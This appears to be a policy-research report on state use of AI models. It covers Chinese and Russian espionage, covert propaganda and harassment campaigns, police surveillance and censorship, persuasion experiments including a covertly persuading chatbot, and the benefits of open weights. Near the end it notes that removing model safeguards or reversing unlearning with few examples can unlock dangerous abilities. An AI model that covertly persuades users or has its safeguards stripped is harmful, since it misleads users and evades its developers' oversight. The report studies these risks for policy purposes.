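If closed models are this useful to spies, the main attraction of open weights may be privacy. Uren (2025) made this argument in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, just after R1 came out. Uren did not expect a capable Chinese model to be a "game changer" for Chinese espionage, since more than 20 China-backed groups were already using Gemini. But Google knew about those groups because it ran Gemini, and its investigators would no longer see their activity if they moved to DeepSeek. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI and GLM-5.2.

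A counterargument is that hackers can already hide from American companies by using resellers and relays. States also have their own ways to hide. Lee writes that the contractors who built QScan also ran a proxy relay, QTRouter, until the US Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026.

A relay hides a user's identity from the model provider, but the provider can still read the requests, whereas self-hosting a model hides both. Anthropic can ban an account that is being used through a relay to attack a foreign ministry, and warn the ministry, without knowing who is behind the account.

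How much this matters depends on how long an operation lasts. Suppose a provider has a 2% chance each day of spotting and closing an attacker's account. The chance that the account survives is:

11 days: 0.98^11 ≈ 80%

90 days: 0.98^90 ≈ 16%

Self-hosting is most useful to groups that hope to stay inside a ministry for months, because each closed account leaves the provider with a record of what they were after. A group that wants to hit many targets in a week or two can accept that risk and open a new account when it loses one.

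Even so, the victim's network records the intrusion, and security companies can analyse the malware. Bitdefender, for example, learned a good deal about SilkParasite without seeing any prompts.

Some hackers evidently think Claude's abilities are worth the risk of detection, since the attack on the Thai organisation came in the first half of 2026, after Anthropic had published its account of GTG-1002. But Anthropic and Google cannot tell from their own records how many groups have moved to private models, because those groups would no longer appear in them. If Google saw fewer Chinese groups on Gemini, the groups might have switched to DeepSeek or become better at disguising their accounts.

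Writers who warn of lost visibility also tend to treat Chinese models and open weights as the same problem. Lee complains that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use, but that would be just as true if DeepSeek had never published its weights. Uren notes that Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work, so Chinese state groups have little need to hide from DeepSeek.

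Open weights offer more privacy to governments other than China's. Russian or Iranian spies who use DeepSeek's service reveal their targets to a Chinese company, and perhaps through it to the Chinese government. They can avoid both American and Chinese observers by running a downloaded copy. APT28 had that option in 2025 but used a model hosted on Hugging Face instead, perhaps because a few routine commands were not worth hiding.

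## Propaganda and harassment campaigns run with local models

There is better evidence of states running open-weight models on their own machines for propaganda than for hacking. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes one case, in which the company had banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

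In mid-October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. The user already had six lines of attack in mind, including accusing Takaichi of far-right leanings, stirring up anger over American tariffs, and sending Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration from fake email accounts posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

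At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered all six themes except Inner Mongolia and listed hashtags the operators had launched. OpenAI's investigators searched for one that translates as "right-wing symbiont" and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi. The user is therefore unlikely to have invented the campaign.

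This is unusually direct evidence that a refusal did not stop a campaign, because the person who was refused later told the same company that the work had gone ahead. AI companies normally don't learn what people do after a refusal, because those people go elsewhere.

It is less clear what replaced ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded only that the campaign appeared to have gone ahead without its model. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reported that the operators had likely used locally hosted Chinese models. That may be right, but OpenAI's evidence about local models comes from the user's other updates. In one monthly report, the user wrote that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. None of these generates images, yet four of the five cartoons on one Pixiv account using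 the hashtag were labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI does not think its own models made them, so the operators probably had another image tool. People could also have written the text without a model, since the user had worked out the plan before asking ChatGPT for help.

Everything known about the local models comes from one user's reports, which were probably written to impress superiors, and OpenAI could not confirm the claim about DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI also competes with the developers of both models and chose which parts of the user's activity to publish. Outsiders cannot check which models the police ran, although they can look up the hashtag.

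### Hundreds of staff and very few readers

In the updates, the user described a much larger effort, calling it "cyber special operations". The user reported 300 operators in a single province and similar teams elsewhere. Together the teams used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and more than 100 tactics. According to the user, operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident who apparently lived in the United States. They also provoked Hui Bo, a critic of the government, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account.

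Much of this activity did not require a language model. In August 2023, well over a year before DeepSeek released R1, operators spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian.

The campaign against Takaichi reached almost nobody. By late November, none of the videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. By the user's own account, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The wider effort did little better. The user's unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got more than 300 shares or comments:

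150 / 50,000 = 0.3%

Low reach matters less for harassment, because the target is the intended reader. A dissident who opens X and finds hundreds of insults and death threats may stop posting even if nobody else sees them. The user claimed that some targets had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not verify most of the user's claims, and several of the named targets still had active accounts at the end of November.

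### CopyCop's own servers

The evidence for self-hosting is stronger in a Russian case. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a network that created more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, mainly to weaken support for Ukraine. The sites pose as local newspapers, political parties or fact-checkers. Recorded Future judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the US Treasury and the Washington Post, the GRU helped pay for Dougan's AI servers.

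Several independent clues suggest that CopyCop runs its own model:

- A server linked to Dougan had a login page for software that people use to chat with models they host themselves.
- In an interview with French media, Dougan showed a script that called a program for running models locally.
- At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama.

Recorded Future is less sure which version of the model CopyCop used. One article on a CopyCop site contained a model reply that gave January 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. The closest match Recorded Future found was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a March 2023 cutoff, though models' answers about their own cutoffs are often wrong. Recorded Future named the two most popular uncensored versions of that model as likely candidates. The exact version matters little here, because both come from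 the same small American model.

Such leftovers also expose the sites as machine-written. Recorded Future thinks the modified model partly causes them, since removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions. A stronger open-weight model might make fewer of these mistakes, which would help CopyCop modestly.

CopyCop has had more success than the Chinese operators, but its AI-written articles do not seem to be why. In June 2024, Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* found that the network's new AI-generated content had received little or no amplification on social media. The stories that spread are typically fabricated scandals, told through deepfakes and fake whistleblowers and then pushed by pro-Russian influencers. The language model mostly rewrites ordinary news so that the sites look like real newspapers.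 Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far only republished such news.

### GoLaxy and other contractors

Chinese government bodies also buy this kind of work from private companies. Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents* published leaked files from one of them, GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Taipei Times reported that GoLaxy had built a database of Taiwanese politicians that recorded their party, career, education and religion. The company's propaganda system was meant to create fake personas tailored to individual targets. Defense One (2025) noted that GoLaxy had apparently worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but that nobody had publicly confirmed direct government control.

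According to SC Media, Goldstein says that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) writes that several companies in this industry have built DeepSeek's R1 into their products or used it as the basis for their own models. Basing a model on R1 requires its weights, but Ohlberg does not say which approach GoLaxy took. GoLaxy claims that DeepSeek made its systems for monitoring public opinion more effective, but it sells these systems and so has an interest in saying this.

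Accounts differ on how far GoLaxy had got. The Record reports that the 399 leaked pages indicate GoLaxy was already using the personas against people in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and perhaps Americans. Ohlberg writes that the fake accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems appeared to be mostly in testing, and people still did much of the work across the industry. Ohlberg's account is safer to rely on, because a company's internal documents and sales material tend to describe what it hopes to do.

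The industry's clearest need is help with foreign languages. Chinese companies can easily hire people to comment on Chinese social media, but few of their staff can write convincingly in other languages. Almost any recent model can help them do so.

### Operators who still chose ChatGPT

Some Chinese operators still use hosted models rather than local ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns whose operators used VPNs to reach ChatGPT from China. The first group probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. It posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and its prompts used terms typical of China's police. OpenAI could not establish exactly who the second group worked for.

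OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest of six levels of reach on the Breakout Scale, which covers activity that stays on one platform. Most of the posts it found had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's finding that the campaigns achieved little is fairly credible because it had reason to make them sound important, as they attacked the company and the data centres it depends on.

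OpenAI could not tell why the operators chose an American model. ChatGPT wrote the comments about electricity prices but refused to produce personal attacks on Li Ying, a well-known Chinese dissident. A local model would mainly let operators like these generate the material that ChatGPT refuses to write and protect them from being banned and exposed.

| Campaign | Model | Distilled from a rival's? | Self-hosted? | State user? |
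|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, according to the user | R1 named in the US agencies' accusation, no accusation about this Qwen version | Yes, according to the user | Yes, according to OpenAI |
| CopyCop | Modified Llama 3 | No accusation | Very likely | Backed by the GRU, according to the US Treasury |
| GoLaxy | DeepSeek | Developer accused | Not reported | Company with state ties, government control unconfirmed |
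| Data-centre campaign | ChatGPT | No accusation | No | Probably a contractor for provincial governments |
| Tariff campaign | ChatGPT | No accusation | No | Possibly police |

The Chinese police case comes close to meeting all three criteria, but the agencies' list of American models is weak evidence that the original R1 was distilled. CopyCop is a better-supported case of a state-backed group hosting a model itself, in this case an American one.

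### How well AI persuades in conversation

Hardly anyone saw these posts, so they don't show whether AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion directly in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, UK participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Across the first two experiments, AI moved people about 14 points more than the control conversation did.

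| Human persuaders | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence.

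Speed seems to explain much of AI's lead in changing attitudes. The AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, which would help a propagandist.

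But among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These experiments used closed models, but open ones can be persuasive too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers paired a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the same size as CopyCop's, with a second model that predicted how much a conversation would change someone's mind. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as GPT-4o. The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations, so a state would need a comparable model and a lot of data to do the same.

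### What happens outside the laboratory

The participants in those experiments were paid to have a conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for the topic to come up. They built a chatbot service, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

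The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In a vote on the policy, that would have meant a shift of about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which would have meant a shift of about 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the weak result. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention basic income at all, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic topics. Being in that group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people can be estimated as:

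0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument, and some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. People in the covert group also found the chatbot more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

The experiment most resembles a government secretly steering a popular chatbot. A police unit with a local model and fake accounts has a harder task, because it has no regular users and must first get strangers to talk to it.

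In a separate single-conversation test, Velez and colleagues compared the two models behind their service. The open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations, and Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.82. A propagandist who switched from Claude to DeepSeek would therefore keep about two-thirds of the persuasive effect.

### Cheaper text or better persuasion

For the campaigns described here, cheaper text is a likelier gain than more persuasive text. *Generative propaganda* examined a propaganda site with ties to Russia and found that it published more disinformation, on a wider range of subjects, after it adopted AI. In a survey experiment, the site's AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

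Better persuasion would add little while so few people see the posts. Suppose that all 108 views of the most popular Takaichi meme came from different people, and that each was as open to persuasion as the participants in the basic-income experiment after a full conversation:

108 × 0.21 ≈ 23 people persuaded

Doubling the meme's persuasiveness would add another 23. An established audience matters far more, and a better language model does not supply one. OpenAI found that Rybar, a Russian network, had used ChatGPT to write seven tweets from a single prompt. An account with more than 600,000 followers posted one and got over 150,000 views, while an account with 827 followers posted another and got 57.

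Private conversations are the main exception, since persuasion matters more there. But an operator posing as an ordinary person would arouse suspicion by sending 300 words in under a second, and at a believable speed, AI did only as well as coached debaters. The advantage would again be cost. The debaters earned £30 an hour before bonuses, so a typical 14-minute conversation costs £7 in wages, while a model as cheap as DeepSeek V4-Pro could probably hold one for less than a penny. An agency could run thousands of these conversations at once if it found enough strangers willing to talk.

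Distillation from the best American models probably matters less for propaganda and harassment than for hacking. Rewriting news in Swahili or insulting a dissident does not require a frontier model, and CopyCop managed with a small Llama model from 2024. Even if the United States stopped all unauthorised distillation, CopyCop could keep using the copy it has.

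## Surveillance and censorship: procurement records and leaks

Police and censors mostly want models to read material, unlike propagandists, who want them to write it. China's police already collect more data than officers can review. AP (2025) described a rural family whose train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, text messages and phone calls all reach the government, and whose house has more than a dozen cameras around it.

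Much of this surveillance works without a language model. In 2020, a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes, according to a police newspaper cited in *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI).

### What a language model adds

Older surveillance systems can find a known face or number plate, but they are much worse at questions they weren't set up to answer. Language models help with four tasks that involve such questions.

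The first is searching video by description. In the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*, Olcott (2026) reports that police can now type "a woman wearing a red hat" into products from Hikvision, China's largest maker of surveillance cameras. Previously, police needed a matching image to retrieve footage automatically. Such software usually converts the words and the video frames into lists of numbers, then returns the frames whose numbers are closest to those of the words.

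A model can also summarise a person's records, such as hotel bookings, messages and police reports. With only a database, an officer has to read them all. Ryan and colleagues report that prison authorities in Fujian say they use DeepSeek to combine prisoners' communications, family background and risk assessments. The other two tasks are reading minority languages and sorting posts for censors.

| Task | Older method | Model it probably needs |
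|---|---|---|
| Searching video by description | Matching a face, a number plate or a sample image | A small one, running in the camera or on a nearby server |
| Summarising a person's records | Database searches, then an officer's reading | A mid-sized one, though a stronger one should make fewer mistakes |
| Reading minority languages | Human readers | One trained on enough text in those languages |
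| Sorting posts | Lists of banned words, then human reviewers | A small one for most posts, a stronger one for satire and coded speech |

The last column is partly inference, but the first row is well supported because the new cameras process video on their own chips. Minority languages are the clearest case where a model's general ability isn't enough. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring. China has about 12 million Uyghurs and 6 million Tibetans, too few for companies to spend much on models in their languages, so the state pays for the work. A government-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and wants to use them to track public opinion.

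Demand for such models is probably growing. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that a Chinese law forbidding parents to teach children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity is so broad that only AI could supply the labour to enforce it.

### Police purchases

Olcott's article draws on 12 police and local-government tenders, with budgets from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. One town in Sichuan set aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras and software to detect abnormal behaviour, or about 5,100 yuan ($757) per camera. A budget like that could cover small models running in or near the cameras, but probably not the hardware to run one as large as Kimi K3.

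The upgrade is also modest next to what came before. China has roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts. If each of them spent 10 million yuan, the total would be:

2,800 × 10 million = 28 billion yuan

Analysts estimate that the first generation of equipment, from the mid-2010s, cost 300 billion. Some local governments that are short of money keep their old cameras and replace only the servers that collect the footage. A tender shows that a police force wants a product, not that the product works, but industry executives told Olcott that the new servers were already saving police in Hangzhou a lot of time.

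DeepSeek's models spread through Chinese local government soon after the company released R1 in January 2025. In February, Hangzhou announced that it had added R1 to its "City Brain", which combines data from across the city. A county police force in Gansu said its own DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements. In March, Shanghai's prosecutors added DeepSeek to a system that already used two other models. If that system recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and get approval. Because overruling the system takes extra work, a weak model could do real damage.

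All these descriptions come from officials. Ryan and colleagues warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, and that some capabilities may so far exist only in marketing. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025, Jamestown Foundation) concludes that most police applications are still pilots and that police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks. That is plausible, but the report's only source for the point about drafting is a 2024 book that predates R1.

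In *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a New York Times report from a police technology conference, Wang found it hard to tell which products worked. Some sellers did have real contracts, including a state-owned company that had won $2 million to help the city of Dongguan build profiles of mobile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contacts. A researcher told Wang that surveillance doesn't need to be very accurate, since people who believe they are being watched will censor themselves. If so, a product can be useful to the police even when its seller exaggerates what it can do.

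### Military requests and contracts

The Chinese military began asking for AI surveillance tools well before R1 was released. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people across WeChat, Douyin and Weibo, including whether they used VPNs. The targets may have been the military's own staff. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments, and Probasco and colleagues stress that the requests don't show whether anyone delivered a working system.

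Cheung and Lau found dozens of military procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The procurement site publishes around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If "dozens" means 50, DeepSeek appeared in about one notice in 90,000. Most of the other notices are presumably for ordinary goods, and secret contracts don't appear on the site, so the low share doesn't show how much the military uses DeepSeek. Companies had won these contracts, which is stronger evidence than a request, but Cheung and Lau don't report how well the products performed.

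Military researchers disagree about DeepSeek. Supporters like that it needs relatively little computing power and runs on Chinese chips. Sceptics report that its tactical advice is unstable, including overly aggressive target choices, and that tests have been too small to support firm conclusions. They also worry that open-source components could expose code or leak data. Some of this research looks superficial. Experts at an artillery academy called R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and both have 671 billion parameters.

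More recent records directly concern self-hosting. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the committees found that the Chinese military had explored running DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on isolated internal networks for software development and AI agents. They also found that the military had sought servers that could run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system, and was interested in "intelligent attack" on cyber ranges.

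An isolated network can't connect to an outside company's service, so the military must have been running these models itself. This case comes closer than Vapor Panda's campaign to a yes on all three questions, because the user was certainly a state, the isolated network implies self-hosting, and American agencies accuse all four developers of distillation. But the records describe exploration and training, and don't identify a victim or an operation. The committees' chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts, so they had a reason to publicise the findings.

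### Leaked data for sorting articles

A leak from early 2025 shows in more detail how a model can sort text for the authorities. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese search company Baidu. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* reported that the data contained 133,000 examples, and Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reported that it totaled 300 gigabytes.

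China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, analysed a small part of the data. Every article came with the same instruction for the model to sort it into one of 38 categories. Military information, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. The instruction also worked in ordinary Chinese chatbots, so it didn't need a specially built model. The sorting was imperfect, and the model put articles about officials convicted of corruption into two different categories.

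The data are good evidence that somebody had automated the sorting of articles, but weaker evidence of what happened to an article afterwards, so the term "censorship machine" overstates the evidence. The instruction gives its purpose as "public opinion monitoring", an industry that also serves companies, and the articles include official announcements that no censor would want to delete. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had made the dataset or that regulators had ordered it.

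*The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, written by Mei (2026) for the research organisation RAND, says that bringing AI into internal security may create new vulnerabilities. The leak is also a small example of this problem. Another leak, from the Chinese security company TopSec, shows the older approach. The company's tools searched websites for sensitive words (The Washington Times, 2025). A simple word list can do that, but it misses anyone who avoids the listed words.

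### Why censors still employ people

China's largest internet companies already sell working AI censorship systems. Ryan and colleagues describe products from Tencent and Baidu that screen text, images and video, and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. They also examined 100 job advertisements for such reviewers from 2025. Employers still wanted "political acumen", and some wanted Uyghur or Tibetan language skills. The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan ($420 to $840) a month.

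A rough calculation shows why companies use both. Suppose a reviewer on $420 a month checks 1,000 posts a day for 22 days, and a model reads 500 tokens per post. At the average prices in AISI's hacking tests, sorting a million posts would cost:

human reviewers: $420 × 1,000,000 / 22,000 ≈ $19,000

Claude Opus: 5 × $85 = $425

DeepSeek V4-Pro: 5 × $1.19 ≈ $6

Now suppose that 1,000 of the million posts break the rules, and that a cheap model catches 900 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

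flagged posts = 900 + 0.02 × 999,000 ≈ 20,900

More than 95% of the flags are false alarms, and checking all of them costs about $400. A better model that makes half as many false alarms would save about $190 in review costs, less than the extra $419 it costs to run Opus. On these invented numbers, a censor has little financial reason to want a frontier model. The main reason to use one would be to catch the 100 posts that the cheap model missed, if those are the ones that start a protest.

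*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which the more a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has to train on. People also keep inventing new code words. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist who has reason to want the censors to fail, notes that posts from foreign platforms help only partly, because people inside China write differently. An American teacher model has the same gap, since it learned about Chinese dissent mostly from text that censors had not deleted.

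### Claude and DeepSeek's political training data

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude, an American model, write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive queries, such as questions about dissidents, party leaders or authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek likely wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. This is the only reported direct link between distillation and a state's control of speech.

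Anthropic published no example and did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were political. It also did not make clear whether Claude wrote safer questions, safer answers or both. The purpose is an inference, but a sensible one, because Chinese rules leave developers little choice. Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard that requires developers to test their models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk.

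Lambert's point that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter for general ability doesn't apply to political steering. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on just 6,400 examples of Chinese state-scripted news, about 4% as many as DeepSeek's exchanges. The trained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time.

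But the same experiment shows that DeepSeek could easily have managed without Claude. State media publish suitable text every day, and DeepSeek could have paid people to write several thousand evasive answers or had its own model draft them. Claude probably made the answers smoother and saved some work. If DeepSeek's accounts had been blocked, its chatbot would probably still have avoided talking freely about Tiananmen Square.

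A censored chatbot restricts what its users can read but doesn't monitor them, so these exchanges are not evidence for Anthropic's warning about mass surveillance.

### A monitoring tool built on Llama

The Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant, which used an American model, is the best-documented surveillance tool whose open-weight model has been named. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company banned. Some of the operators wrote sales material for the tool. It was meant to search posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China. The operators claimed that its findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

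Another account in the group used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to belong to the tool. The code most often referred to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which it ran through a free program for hosting models locally. Llama was supposed to do both the analysis and the writing. A model of that size fits on a good desktop computer, which supports the view that sorting posts doesn't require a frontier model.

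OpenAI could not verify the sales claims or see whether anyone had used the code. Meta did not confirm that its model was involved, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT "Seem to Originate from China"*. OpenAI learned of the tool because the operators used ChatGPT to write its sales material and fix its code. If they had used a local model for that work too, no AI company would have seen any of it.

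| Case | Model | Distilled from a rival's? | Self-hosted? | State user? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military's isolated networks | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Developers accused | Yes, by implication | Yes | Exploration |
| Military contracts | DeepSeek | Developer accused | Not reported | Yes | Contracts awarded |
| Hangzhou City Brain | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 named in the US agencies' accusation | Not reported | Yes | In use, according to the city |
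| Shanghai prosecutors | DeepSeek and two others | DeepSeek accused | Not reported | Yes | In use, according to officials |
| Hangzhou police video | Not reported | Unknown | Yes | Yes | In use, according to industry executives |
| Leaked article sorting | Not identified | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Working instruction, use unknown |
| Qianyue tool | Llama 3.1 | No accusation | Code written for it | Claimed customers | Code and sales material |

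### What distillation and open release change in China

China built its surveillance state without distilled open-weight models. ChinaFile, an online magazine, analysed about 76,000 government procurement notices for surveillance technology from between 2004 and May 2020. In 2022, police tracked down people who had covered their faces while protesting against Covid lockdowns. American companies supplied much of the foreign technology that helped China, through ordinary sales made years before anyone could distill Claude.

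Distillation has added little to this surveillance so far. Most of the suppliers in these records, including Hikvision, Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and the speech-recognition company iFlytek, are not among the six developers that the US agencies accuse. By October 2024, 89 Chinese courts and other judicial bodies were using iFlytek's own language model. A lack of money, scattered data and old equipment seem to be the main obstacles for local governments, and a better model would fix none of them. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus* cites a policy paper in which even Anthropic emphasized computing power rather than distillation, tying the growth of AI surveillance by 2028 to China's access to that power.

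Distillation could become more important if police start using agents that follow thousands of people and decide for themselves what to look up. That work is more like hacking than sorting posts, and the agent skills that MiniMax allegedly copied would be useful for it. Distillation could also help with surveillance in minority languages, because a frontier model that reads Uyghur well could write or translate large amounts of training text for a weaker one. Ryan and colleagues don't report that any Chinese laboratory has done this, but it would address a shortage of training text that has been slow to improve through spending alone.

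Open release has probably had a larger effect than distillation. Within about two months of R1's release, a city government, a county police force, a prison authority and Shanghai's prosecutors had all announced that they were using DeepSeek. Some may have wanted to look modern, but a free model that anyone can install makes it easy for thousands of local offices to try one without negotiating with a developer. Without open weights, adoption would have been slower and more expensive, but still possible. Baidu already sells a version of its censorship system that customers can install on their own servers, and a Chinese developer could sell the police a closed model in the same way.

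### Governments that buy or copy such systems

There is little evidence from outside China. Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, but most of what they document abroad is research and planning. The Minzu University laboratory, for example, also wants to monitor public opinion in countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes. That would be Chinese surveillance of foreigners rather than a foreign government's surveillance of its own people.

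Law summarises a leak, analysed by the research group InterSecLab, about exported systems that examine a country's internet traffic, look for unusual patterns and score users for suspicious behaviour. Analysts then review the alerts and adjust the sensitivity. None of this requires a language model, distilled or otherwise. The buyer gets equipment connected to the national network, which is much harder to obtain than a model.

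A government that already has such equipment could add a downloaded model cheaply. If a security service intercepts 100,000 messages a day and has ten people who can each read 500, they can read 5% of the messages. Having a model sort all 100,000 would cost about 60 cents a day at V4-Pro's average price, and the staff could then read the 5,000 that look most interesting.

Compared with having no AI, this service would gain far more than China's police did, because it has no equivalent of Baidu or iFlytek. But it could already use an older open model such as Llama 3.1, which Qianyue's developers evidently thought good enough for posts on Western platforms. A newer, distilled model would add most where the older one handles the local language poorly. Researchers could measure this without access to a security service by having both models sort the same public posts in Amharic or Burmese and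 comparing the results with those of native speakers.

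## Weighing the risks against the benefits of open access

A hospital or a small software company may want a downloaded model for the same reasons a security service does. It is cheap, it keeps data on the user's own computers, and nobody else can switch it off. A rule that kept such models from security services would usually keep them from these users too.

### What users gain

The simplest benefit of open access is privacy, because a hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't have to send patients' records to an outside company. Tse and colleagues add that local models work where internet connections are unreliable, and that users can adapt them to languages and specialised jobs that large developers neglect.

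Chinese open-weight models are also cheap. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compares two models that had the same score on an index of general ability in January 2026. A million tokens cost $1.20 with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and $4.81 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Openness probably explains only part of the difference, because Beijing subsidises the use of Chinese models and Chinese customers are reluctant to pay much for software.

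Independence from a foreign supplier became a practical concern in June 2026, when the US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

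Nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already downloaded, but the next version depends on a Chinese developer and the Chinese government. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University brief, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) also note that Huawei sells DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in sub-Saharan Africa. Customers of that service use an open-weight model but still depend on a foreign company to run it.

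Safety researchers need weights to study how a model works internally and what happens when someone tampers with it. For example, developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research that reversed such unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without the weights. Much of this work can use small models, but Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger ones, so tests on small models may understate the problem.

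### The Hugging Face incident

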